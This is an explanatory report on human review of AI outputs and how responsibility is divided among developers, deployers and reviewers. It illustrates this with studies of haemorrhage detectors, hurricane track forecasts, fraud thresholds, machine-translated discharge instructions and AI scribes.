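# Human review of AI decisions and the division of responsibility among people

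## What human review of AI decisions is for

In human review of AI decisions, a person judges what an artificial intelligence system produces and accepts, changes or rejects it. Hospitals, lenders, courts, welfare agencies and armed forces all use some form of it, and governments often require it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty US government policies that call for human oversight of algorithmic decisions or human involvement in them. Human review usually comes with a promise that the person stays responsible for the result. But it is often unclear what the reviewer is supposed to achieve, and without knowing that, nobody can tell whether the review works.

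Doctors who suspect bleeding inside the skull order a CT scan, which uses X-rays to image the head in slices. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) describes how these scans were reviewed at 67 medical organisations in Moscow. The images went automatically to AI software, which returned a second set within six minutes, with the suspect areas marked and a probability of bleeding. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading such images, then wrote the conclusion and could consult the AI's result but did not have to. Some hospitals add another person. At Geneva University Hospitals, a resident, who is still in specialist training, writes a preliminary report, which becomes final once a board-certified radiologist verifies it.

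The flag alone would be a poor basis for a diagnosis. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector alongside the Geneva readers for three months and hid its results from them. According to the final reports, 331 of 2,153 scans showed a haemorrhage. The software missed 53 of these and raised 101 false alarms, so roughly one flag in four was wrong. Thickened membranes caused the most false alarms, but calcium deposits, blood vessels and image artefacts also caused some. The residents missed 12 haemorrhages, six of which the software had marked.

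The radiologist here is the reviewer, the person whose job is to judge an AI output. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from that output. The company that builds the software is the developer (the "provider" in European Union law), and the hospital that uses it in its own decisions is the deployer.

### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" means that a person must act or approve before an AI output takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the AI acts unless a person watching it steps in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Its test is whether a decision still comes out when the person is taken away. There is no diagnosis without the radiologist in Moscow, so the radiologist is in the loop. Detectors of this kind can also move suspected bleeds to the top of the reading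 list. If the software reorders the list by itself and a coordinator can move a scan back, the coordinator is on the loop.

So one product in one department may have people in both positions, and some functions allow neither. Baum and Laux mention a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person may still be able to adjust its trigger distance beforehand.

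People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely, partly because it developed in several fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three. In aviation, the human had to prevent unintended harm from an automated system. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential action. In machine learning, the human supplies labels or feedback from which the system learns. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, points out that anyone who marks an email as spam is in a loop of this last kind, though improving a classifier this way is very different from reviewing a diagnosis.

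### Three aims, in order of difficulty

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has named and trained these people. The work may be spread over several layers, from the radiologist who corrects one report to staff who watch for long-term trends or breaches of the rules. Under this definition, oversight is effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe, so signing every report is not enough by itself.

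Gaube and colleagues then distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. If the detector goes down overnight, the radiologist reads the scans unaided. Even this takes preparation, because the person must know the current situation when they take over and must still be able to do the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1983 warning by the automation researcher Bainbridge that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills fade, so the operator is least ready when the system stops.

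Error detection is harder because there is often no sign that the AI has failed. The software can label a scan negative when it shows a thin bleed, and the radiologist has to find the bleed and then decide to override. The share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct is the catch rate. Reviewers can catch many errors and still leave a bad process. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its automated findings were wrong, and where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 per cent of the accusations were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the reviewers helped.

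The most demanding aim is synergy, in which a person and AI together do better than either would alone. For that, reviewers must also leave correct outputs unchanged. A second measure, the false override rate, is the share of correct AI outputs that reviewers wrongly change. The Moscow study illustrates both measures. Experts checked 3,409 scans, 1,101 of them with bleeding. The AI services missed 45 bleeds, all of which the radiologists reported. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds that the AI had found, about 1 per cent of its correct detections. On scans without bleeding, the AI raised 293 false alarms and the radiologists raised four.

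The study showed that radiologists with access to the software beat the software alone. That looks close to synergy, but the study had no group of radiologists working without the AI, so it can't show whether the software made them any better. In the 12 missed cases, a correct answer was available but did not reach the report.

*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* covers 682 trauma patients and reports that AI and junior radiologists together detected haemorrhages better than either did alone. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covers 3,902 examinations, the software flagged 24 haemorrhages that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of these and missed the other eight, so adding a second radiologist instead of the software would have brought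 most of the gain.

### Someone who answers, and a lawful decision

Organisations have people review AI decisions partly to reduce errors, but several of the nine possible reasons listed by Crootof and colleagues have little to do with accuracy. A person can explain a decision, and someone who has lost a job or a parole hearing needs that explanation to accept or contest the outcome. Some argue that letting a machine decide a serious matter reduces the person affected to a data record, and that having a human decide shows respect. Rahwan emphasises accountability, because somebody who would bear the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to prevent it. A regulator may also want a person involved just to slow the process down.

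Human review is also meant to keep decisions lawful. European data-protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", while the EU's AI Act sets a different test by requiring effective oversight of high-risk systems.

A review can serve one of these aims and fail another. If a doctor explains an AI's wrong diagnosis to a patient without noticing the mistake, the patient has someone to answer for the diagnosis, but the error remains. An anonymous checker may correct hundreds of errors without any affected person learning whom to ask about a decision.

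### Nominal oversight and automation bias

Nominal oversight is review that exists on paper but has little or no effect on outcomes. Baum and Laux describe a person who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without judging any of them. This person is in the loop, since nothing proceeds without the click, but oversees nothing. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop serve mainly to show that somebody has done something about automation. In this report, meaningful review is review by someone who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them.

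Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is a common reason that human review becomes a formality. Having too much to review can have the same effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and repeatedly ask for permission. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

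Reviewers may also distrust the machine and still feel pressure to agree with it. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who had a haemorrhage detector available while reading scans remotely. Only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and only four said they looked less thoroughly after a negative result. Yet 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. The low figures for trust are weak evidence against automation bias, because people may not notice it in themselves. The legal worry is easier to believe, and it gives a reviewer a reason to defer that is unrelated to the scan.

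### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a detector correctly flags bleeding on a scan, but the radiologist sees none and clears it, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. In what sense is the radiologist responsible? *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role, causal, moral and legal responsibility.

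Role responsibility is the duty that comes with the job. The radiologist had a duty to read the scan and report on it before anything went wrong. Causal responsibility is the person's actual contribution to the outcome. Here it is large, because the software correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist cleared the scan anyway. It would be smaller if the software had also missed the bleed. Moral responsibility is the blame a person deserves, and a fair judgment would consider how much time the radiologist had and how many false alarms had come before. Legal responsibility, or liability, is what a court would impose.

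Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already showing. The figure was 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag, although the missed bleed and the injury were identical. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with the same hypothetical case, in which both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed. Half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. The participants were reading a short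 scenario, not deciding a case in court, but their view of the radiologist's liability changed with the order of work and the disclosure of error rates. A hospital may have more control over the order of work than the radiologist does.

A person can have role responsibility for a decision but little causal responsibility for its outcome. Douer and Meyer used information theory to measure how much a human contributes to the outcomes of a combined human-machine system, and found that the share is often low even when the human holds major functions. Their model assumes a stable system with fully known characteristics, so any figure for a real hospital would be approximate. They also describe a double bind in which operators have a duty but lack the authority to carry it out. Such an operator may become what Crootof and colleagues, borrowing from Elish and Hwang, call a "liability sponge", someone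 who takes the blame for a result they could not change. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable, because no one could foresee or control it.

### Technical and social responsibility

The duties people have before any harm occurs can also be divided by subject into technical and social responsibility. Technical responsibility is the duty to make sure the system works as claimed. This duty covers the system's data, accuracy, known limits, monitoring and interface. Social responsibility is the duty to decide what the system is for, which errors are tolerable and how to treat the people it affects. It also includes answering to those people.

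The detector's threshold for raising a flag involves both. A lower threshold catches more bleeds and typically brings more false alarms. Engineers can measure the two error rates at each setting, but they can't determine by measurement how many needless follow-up scans are worth accepting to avoid one missed bleed. Rahwan makes a similar distinction. A human operator can keep a machine to goals everyone shares, such as landing a plane safely, but trade-offs between values, and the question of who benefits and who bears the burdens, need some form of agreement in society.

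Who owes which duty depends on what the AI is doing. Four roles serve here as a working classification, not an established standard:

- A simulator generates what might happen, or how people might respond, under stated assumptions.
- A predictor estimates an unknown fact or a future outcome for a real case.
- A translator turns existing content into another form, such as another language, a transcript or a summary.
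- An automator takes or carries out a decision without waiting for a person.

The EU's AI Act lists outputs including predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. This list does not match the four roles exactly, since "content" could come from a simulator or a translator. A product can also change roles. The haemorrhage detector is a predictor when it marks scans for a radiologist, but it becomes an automator once it reorders the reading list by itself.

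## Who is responsible for what when AI simulates or predicts

Suppose a coastal county wants to know how long it would take to evacuate its beach towns before a hurricane. A simulator could report that if 60 per cent of households leave by car at noon, the last car crosses the bridge eleven hours later. A predictor could report a 30 per cent chance that the storm now in the Gulf will flood the beach on Friday. The county will know by Saturday whether the beach flooded, but it can check the simulated evacuation directly only if 60 per cent of households do leave by car at noon. Much of the division of duties follows from this difference in what the county can check.

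### Simulated events

The simulated clearance time could mislead the county if the software moves cars across the bridge faster than real traffic would go, or if households do not leave at noon. The developer is responsible for the accuracy of the simulated traffic. Its technical duties are to run the software on past evacuations, compare simulated with recorded clearance times, and state the range of conditions in which the two agreed. If between 40 and 70 per cent of households left in those evacuations, a result for 95 per cent is an extrapolation, even though the software prints it with the same precision.

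The county has a social duty to choose the scenarios. If it simulates only households with cars, it will have no plan for households without them, and better traffic data won't reveal the omission. A typical error with simulators is to forget that a result depends on the scenario's assumptions. For example, someone may treat a simulated time of eleven hours as the time the evacuation will take, and schedule the evacuation order by it.

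### Simulated people

The county also needs to know how many residents would refuse to leave. A survey takes time, while a language model can quickly answer in the character of, say, a retired widower in a mobile home. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) reviews many systems that imitate people. One project simulated the attitudes and behaviour of 1,052 real individuals. Another gave a model demographic descriptions and checked whether its answers were distributed like those of people who fit the descriptions. A third tested whether models given such descriptions could reproduce the results of surveys on climate change.

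If a model imitates a particular person, the developer can ask both the same new questions and count how often they agree. But high agreement can hide a serious fault. Suppose 70 of 100 residents would evacuate and 30 would stay, and every simulated resident answers "evacuate". The simulation is right about 70 per cent of individuals but misses everyone who will need rescuing. So the developer also has to compare the spread of real and simulated answers within each group, using questions whose answers the model could not have seen in training. The match may hold only for certain populations, topics and dates, which the developer should name.

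Olteanu and colleagues cite research on this fault, called flattening, in which a model answers as if all members of a group thought alike. The same research also covers misportrayal, in which a model gives an outsider's idea of a group instead of what its members would say. A county could easily overlook either fault, because each simulated answer sounds plausible when read alone.

Olteanu and colleagues accept that better models might fix both faults, but they also report an objection that would apply even to accurate simulations. Being asked for their views gives people some power over the result, and decision-makers have often left minorities out, so replacing members of those groups with simulations would repeat the exclusion. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish a stand-in that a person has chosen from one that replaces the person to their detriment, and they give the replacement of survey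 respondents as an example of the second kind.

This objection is stronger for some uses than for others. If the county uses simulated residents to find confusing wording before it surveys real ones, residents still get their say, and the real survey will expose a bad simulation. But if it uses simulated residents to decide where to put shelters, the real ones lose their say. Officials who answer to the residents have to make that choice, though accuracy figures can inform it.

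The same technique can also make predictions. Olteanu and colleagues mention models that imitate individual US Supreme Court justices to forecast their decisions. Once the court rules, anyone can see whether the forecast was right.

### Calibration

A single outcome shows little about whether a probability was sound. If a forecaster gives a storm a 30 per cent chance of forming and it forms, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Checking a predictor's calibration requires many cases. It is calibrated if events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and the same holds for its other probabilities.

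The US National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, publishes checks of its forecasts against what happened. Its forecasters estimate the chance that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone, in steps of ten percentage points. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, though cyclones formed slightly more often than expected when forecasters gave a chance of 70 to 90 per cent. In the seven-day forecasts, chances of 10 to 30 per cent were too low. The same check works for forecasts made by AI, although people made these.

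Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful, because a forecaster who gave every disturbance the long-run average probability would also be well calibrated. NHC therefore also measures the skill of its storm position forecasts, which is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline. The baseline uses the behaviour of past storms and the storm's current motion but no information about the rest of the atmosphere.

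skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official two-day forecast missed the storm's centre by 53.4 nautical miles on average (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). The baseline missed by 190.6, so the official forecast's error was 72 per cent smaller.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Forecasters can always compare a storm's path with their forecast, because the forecast doesn't affect the path. Predictions about people, however, often change which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose a lender gives 1,000 applicants a credit score (which EU law can treat as a decision in itself), lends to the 700 who look safest and refuses the other 300. It learns which of the 700 repay but not how many of the 300 would have repaid, so it can't check the scores on which it refused them. Courts that release some defendants before trial and detain others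 have the same problem, because a detained person can't skip a hearing.

The court also cannot assume that the defendants it released resemble those it detained. Judges may release defendants with high risk scores only when something in the courtroom reassures them. If the judges are good at this, the high-scoring defendants they release will behave better than the detained ones would have, and the predictor will seem to overestimate risk. A developer who then lowers the scores will understate the risk posed by the detained defendants.

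A lender can learn some of the missing outcomes by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. The statistics are simple, but somebody has to decide whether the knowledge is worth the bad loans, and a court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random. The technical duty is to state which outcomes are missing and how far that weakens the accuracy figures. Deciding how much loss or risk, if any, to accept in order to observe those outcomes is a social duty.

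Recorded outcomes can also mislead, because they may depend on who was looking and when. McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate*, found that predictions of a tropical cyclone's start are more likely after sunrise than before. They trace this to the way institutions examine visible satellite images. An AI trained on such records would learn patterns in the institutions' routines as well as in the weather. Fraud records have the same weakness if investigators examined some claimants more closely than others.

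### When a probability is high enough to act on

Even a calibrated probability doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a welfare agency's predictor gives the probability p that a claim is fraudulent, and the agency can either accuse the claimant or leave the claim alone. Let C_FP be the harm from a false alarm (a false accusation) and C_FN the harm from a miss (an undetected fraud). The simplest version assumes that correct decisions do no harm.

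If the agency accuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Accusing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the agency should accuse a claimant only when the probability of fraud is above 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If 100 claims each have a 0.8 probability of fraud, accusing all the claimants produces 20 false accusations with a harm of 9 each, or 180 in total. Accusing none produces 80 missed frauds with a harm of 1 each, or 80 in total. So when a false accusation is nine times as bad, the agency should accuse none of these claimants, although most of them committed fraud.

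The arithmetic is technical, and so is making sure that predictions made with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. But how to weigh the two errors is a social judgment, as it was with the haemorrhage detector. Two agencies that weigh them differently could run the same software on the same claims and accuse different people without either making a mistake. A developer who ships the software with a threshold of 0.5 has in effect treated the two errors as equally bad, whether or not anybody discussed it.

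The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how much worse one kind of error must be than the other to justify an existing practice. Only 7 per cent of the automated fraud findings made by Michigan's MIDAS system were correct. Accusing everyone the system flagged makes sense only if missing a fraud is more than 13 times as bad as making a false accusation, a ratio that a legislature seems very unlikely to approve.

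The derivation assumes that the agency has only two options. Usually it can also ask the claimant for documents, and a needless request does far less harm than a false accusation. If a needless request is a quarter as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold for requesting documents is a fraud probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. Human review often works this way, with a low threshold for flagging a case and a higher one for acting on it. But if the reviewer accepts every flag without checking, the agency ends up accusing people at the 0.2 threshold.

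### Hurricanes: the developer, the forecasters and the officials

In some uses of AI, one organisation makes the prediction and another decides what to do. McGovern and her co-authors describe a neural network that predicts when shallow water on the Texas coast will get cold enough to stun sea turtles. Government agencies use its predictions to discuss with shipping companies when to stop traffic, and barge operators then stop voluntarily. Hurricane forecasting has a similar division, but far more is at stake, and there are published scores for both the AI and the people.

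Google DeepMind, the developer, builds the model. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), it is the company's general weather model, not a hurricane-specific one, and can generate 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm. NHC, the deployer, tested the new AI tools with its partners before using any of them in operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. It began using AI models in late June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's to some of its consensus aids, which combine the results of several models.

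Hurricane specialists at the National Hurricane Center are the reviewers, who compare the models, look at the observations and write an official forecast every six hours. They are in the loop because no official forecast comes out without them. State and local officials then decide whom to evacuate.

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the official forecasts with DeepMind's on the same occasions in 2025. These are the average errors in the position of the storm's centre, in nautical miles:

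| Hours ahead | Atlantic, NHC | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, NHC | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The model's error three days ahead in the Atlantic was 18 per cent smaller than NHC's. NHC did better there at five days, but that figure is based on only 59 forecasts. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the model was not yet available. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model's lead continued in 2026, with tracks through 6 September as much as 30 per cent better than NHC's at five days.

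Hogsett says in the Q&A that the official forecast is better than any single model. That was fair for the older models, the best of which had about 5 per cent less skill than NHC on Atlantic tracks from 2023 to 2025. But by NHC's own 2025 scores, the official forecast was not better than DeepMind's model.

### What the forecasters add

If the specialists had copied DeepMind's three-day Atlantic tracks in 2025, their average error on these storms would have been about 15 nautical miles smaller. They could not have known this in advance, because the model was new and good track forecasts didn't guarantee good forecasts of strength. Lowry describes an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that showed similar promise on tracks that season but forecast storm strength worse than a simple climatology would have. After two seasons of good results from DeepMind's model,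 though, a specialist who departs from its track needs a stronger reason.

Human forecasters have a better record on a storm's strength than on its path. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, NHC's wind-speed forecasts were more accurate than DeepMind's at every lead time, with an average error of 10.5 knots against 12.9 at three days. In the Atlantic the two were close. Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 160 knots. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, NHC had predicted a 125-knot hurricane over western Jamaica five days earlier, when Melissa was still a 40-knot tropical storm. Up to four days ahead, the official forecasts had smaller errors in strength than all the models and consensus aids.

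Some of this advantage may come from combining models, which software can do without a specialist. HCCA, an automated blend that corrects its component models for past errors, was less accurate than NHC on Atlantic wind speeds in 2025, with an error of 17.7 knots at three days compared with NHC's 14.6. But Lowry reports that HCCA had the best record on storm strength in 2026 through early September. A fair test of the specialists therefore has to compare them with both the best automated blend and the best single model.

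AI weather models start from current atmospheric conditions, which observations help establish. This makes it only partly convincing when Dan Brown, operations chief at the National Hurricane Center, says in an AFP report published by eNCA that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure. But people also decide where to gather the observations. When hurricanes Humberto and Imelda formed close together in 2025 and the models disagreed about Imelda's path, aircraft circled both systems on the same flights for the first time. Reinhart credits the flights with getting more data into the models. Scoring forecasters only on how they change a model's output leaves out this work.

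Forecasters also keep the forecast steady. Model forecasts can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and specialists prefer to wait until they are confident a shift is a real trend. Lowry writes that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this, because large evacuations are hard to plan around a forecast that keeps changing. During Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than NHC, but its forecasts at first shifted far more. Cangialosi and colleagues found that NHC's four- and five-day tracks from 2023 to 2025 were steadier than those of the models they compared, which did not include DeepMind's.

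How much accuracy to give up for steadier forecasts is a social question, and the National Hurricane Center currently decides it for the officials who use its forecasts. The argument for giving up accuracy depends on officials making better decisions with the steadier track. Track scores can measure how much accuracy is lost, but not whether those decisions improve.

### Hurricane Isaias and the evacuation orders

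Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle in October 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start. A weather company founded by Hogsett, who had left NHC by then, analysed the landfall forecasts. According to its figures, given in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead. Two leading physics-based systems placed landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that the center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

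EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that NHC moved its track east on the morning of 7 October but kept it west of DeepMind's average track. NHC also issued coastal watches because some of the eastern projections showed a stronger and faster storm. An official who looked only at NHC's track would have missed that possibility. Brennan describes this part of the job as translating the forecast into hazards, and he wants people to pay attention to those hazards.

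Okaloosa County declared a state of emergency at 5 p.m. that day, as Crestview News Bulletin's *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias* (2026) reports. The storm came ashore near Destin, in that county, on the evening of 9 October. Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Evacuations and Shelters Open Across Northwest Florida as Isaias Approaches* (2026) reports that Okaloosa ordered a mandatory evacuation of coastal areas in zones A and B. Neighbouring Walton County's mandatory evacuation covered zones A, B and C, mainly because of a storm surge that could reach seven feet in places.

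The radio station attributes Walton's order to the county. ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis ordered the evacuations in Walton, Okaloosa and five other counties. A resident who wanted to question an order would need to know which account was right.

The threshold rule helps explain how two counties could reasonably evacuate different zones for the same storm. Suppose officials consider leaving people in a flooded zone 19 times as bad as moving them needlessly. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 19), or 5 per cent. If 80 of 1,000 scenarios bring dangerous water into zone C, the estimated probability is 8 per cent and officials should order the evacuation, even if the most likely track would leave the zone dry. A county with many hospital patients might consider a needless evacuation more harmful, because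 moving patients could endanger them, so it might set a higher threshold and wait at the same 8 per cent.

This calculation depends less on the average track error than on whether the scenarios give reliable probabilities. DeepMind and NHC can check whether floods that appear in 8 per cent of scenarios happen about 8 per cent of the time. The officials have to supply the figure of 19.

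## Who is responsible for what when AI translates or acts

Of the four roles, the translator should be the easiest to review, because a reviewer can check a translation against the original immediately but has to wait until Friday to check a hurricane forecast for Friday. In practice, the reviewer often can't read one of the two languages, never sees the original, or has no time to go through it. With an automator, nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect, so people have to exercise their judgement when they design the rule or when someone appeals.

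### Errors that a reader cannot see

Hospitals send patients home with written instructions, and many families need them in another language. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, took 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Professional translators and a Microsoft translation engine each put them into four languages. Other professionals then scored 148 sections in each language without knowing which version they were reading. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient. These are the shares of sections with such errors:

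| Language | AI | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One of the instructions told patients who did not feel good to take their rescue medicines as well as their regular ones. The translation kept "I do not feel good" and dropped the rest. The result was a complete sentence, so a parent could read it without suspecting that anything was missing. In another case, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". Any reader would notice this error, and the study rated it less harmful than the omitted medicine instruction.

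An omission isn't visible in the translation, so a reviewer can find it only by checking the original. A plausible change of meaning is just as hard to see, because the sentence reads equally well if "15 ml" becomes "5 ml". A Somali speaker who knows no English can judge whether the Somali is clear and natural, which translators call fluency, but not whether it matches the English. The nurse who hands over the sheet can often read the English but not the Somali.

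Fluency is a poor measure of accuracy. The scorers rated the software's Spanish translations clearly less fluent than the professionals' (3.82 against 4.20 out of 5), but rated the two almost equally on the harmfulness of errors (4.66 and 4.69, where higher is safer). A reviewer who judged by style would have preferred the professional translations for a reason that had little to do with safety.

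The Seattle engine was an older kind of software, built only for translation. The hospital's language staff preferred it to a large language model in a small trial, and its informatics leaders feared that a language model would invent content. Newer evidence is more favourable to language models, at least in Spanish. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet translated 100 sets of instructions, and Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged the results accurate. But Spanish was also the older engine's best language, so a hospital can't infer from this result how well a language model would translate into Somali.

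An average over all four languages would have hidden the difference between Spanish and Somali. The developer therefore has a technical duty to report error rates for each language, and the deployer has to test the software on its own documents. The Seattle hospital also tried to improve the engine by giving it professionally translated documents. Only the Vietnamese output improved, and the vendor did not offer the option for Somali, where the errors were worst.

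Whether to use the software for Somali at all is a social question. Martos and colleagues write that a professional translation commonly takes several days, so without the software, a family going home this afternoon may get a sheet in English. Hospital managers have to decide whether a fast translation with dangerous gaps is better than an English sheet, or whether to pay for faster human translators.

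### The US rule on machine translation in health care

American health regulations limit the hospital's choice. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Instructions about a child's medicines would meet at least one of these conditions.

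The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) justified the requirement with a literature review. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, HHS concluded that all studies showed error rates too high for use in health settings. That conclusion is now too broad given the Spanish results, though the Somali results support it.

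The rule was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026, although a federal court had struck down other parts of the same package in October 2025. HHS announced in June 2026 that the ruling covered only gender identity. It said it would keep enforcing the protections against national origin discrimination. In late July, HHS removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that this change was limited to Title VI, so it did not change the translation rule.

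The rule requires a qualified translator, which excludes the English-speaking nurse and the bilingual cousin, but it doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. A qualified translator who only skims the Somali for fluency may still miss the rescue medicines. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* proposes that hospitals treat a language model's output as a first draft and leave the final review to the translator. It also suggests letting translators refuse the tool for some projects. This matters for Somali because a translator who expects to correct nine sections in ten may do better to start from the English. If the hospital insists on the draft and allows only enough time to skim it, the translator is responsible for a text that the hospital has made hard to correct.

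Even a careful professional will miss some errors. In the Seattle study, 20 of the 34 sets of Chinese instructions produced by professionals contained at least one clinically impactful error.

### Transcripts and clinical notes

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, distinguishes a transcript, which should contain everything people said, from a doctor's note, where the doctor has to judge what to leave out. A sentence missing from a transcript is always an error, but one missing from a note is an error only if it mattered to the patient's care. Someone without clinical knowledge can't determine that by comparing the note with a recording.

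AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, sometimes with mistakes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. The same clinic caught a more dangerous error. After a patient described past cancer treatment, a cardiologist's scribe drafted the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". Cardiologists do not normally give that advice, but the sentence would not look out of place in a medical record. The article holds the clinician "fully responsible for what is signed".

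*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors occur. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors volunteered to use an AI scribe for two months in 2024. They produced 7,545 notes with it and rated 356 of the drafts. In 18 per cent of those drafts, the scribe had left out something the doctor would have included. In 11.5 per cent, it had added something nobody had discussed, and in 9.3 per cent, it had misused or misattributed something someone had said. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3 per cent, had an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another omitted a CT scan the doctor had mentioned.

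The true share of omissions may be higher, because a doctor can spot an invented diagnosis by reading the draft but has to remember a symptom to notice that it is missing. Half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and nobody compared the drafts with recordings. The volunteers may also have been unusually enthusiastic about the technology. The scribe is a 2024 product, so the rates may not hold for current ones. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found omissions in all of them, so the Davis result was not limited to one vendor.

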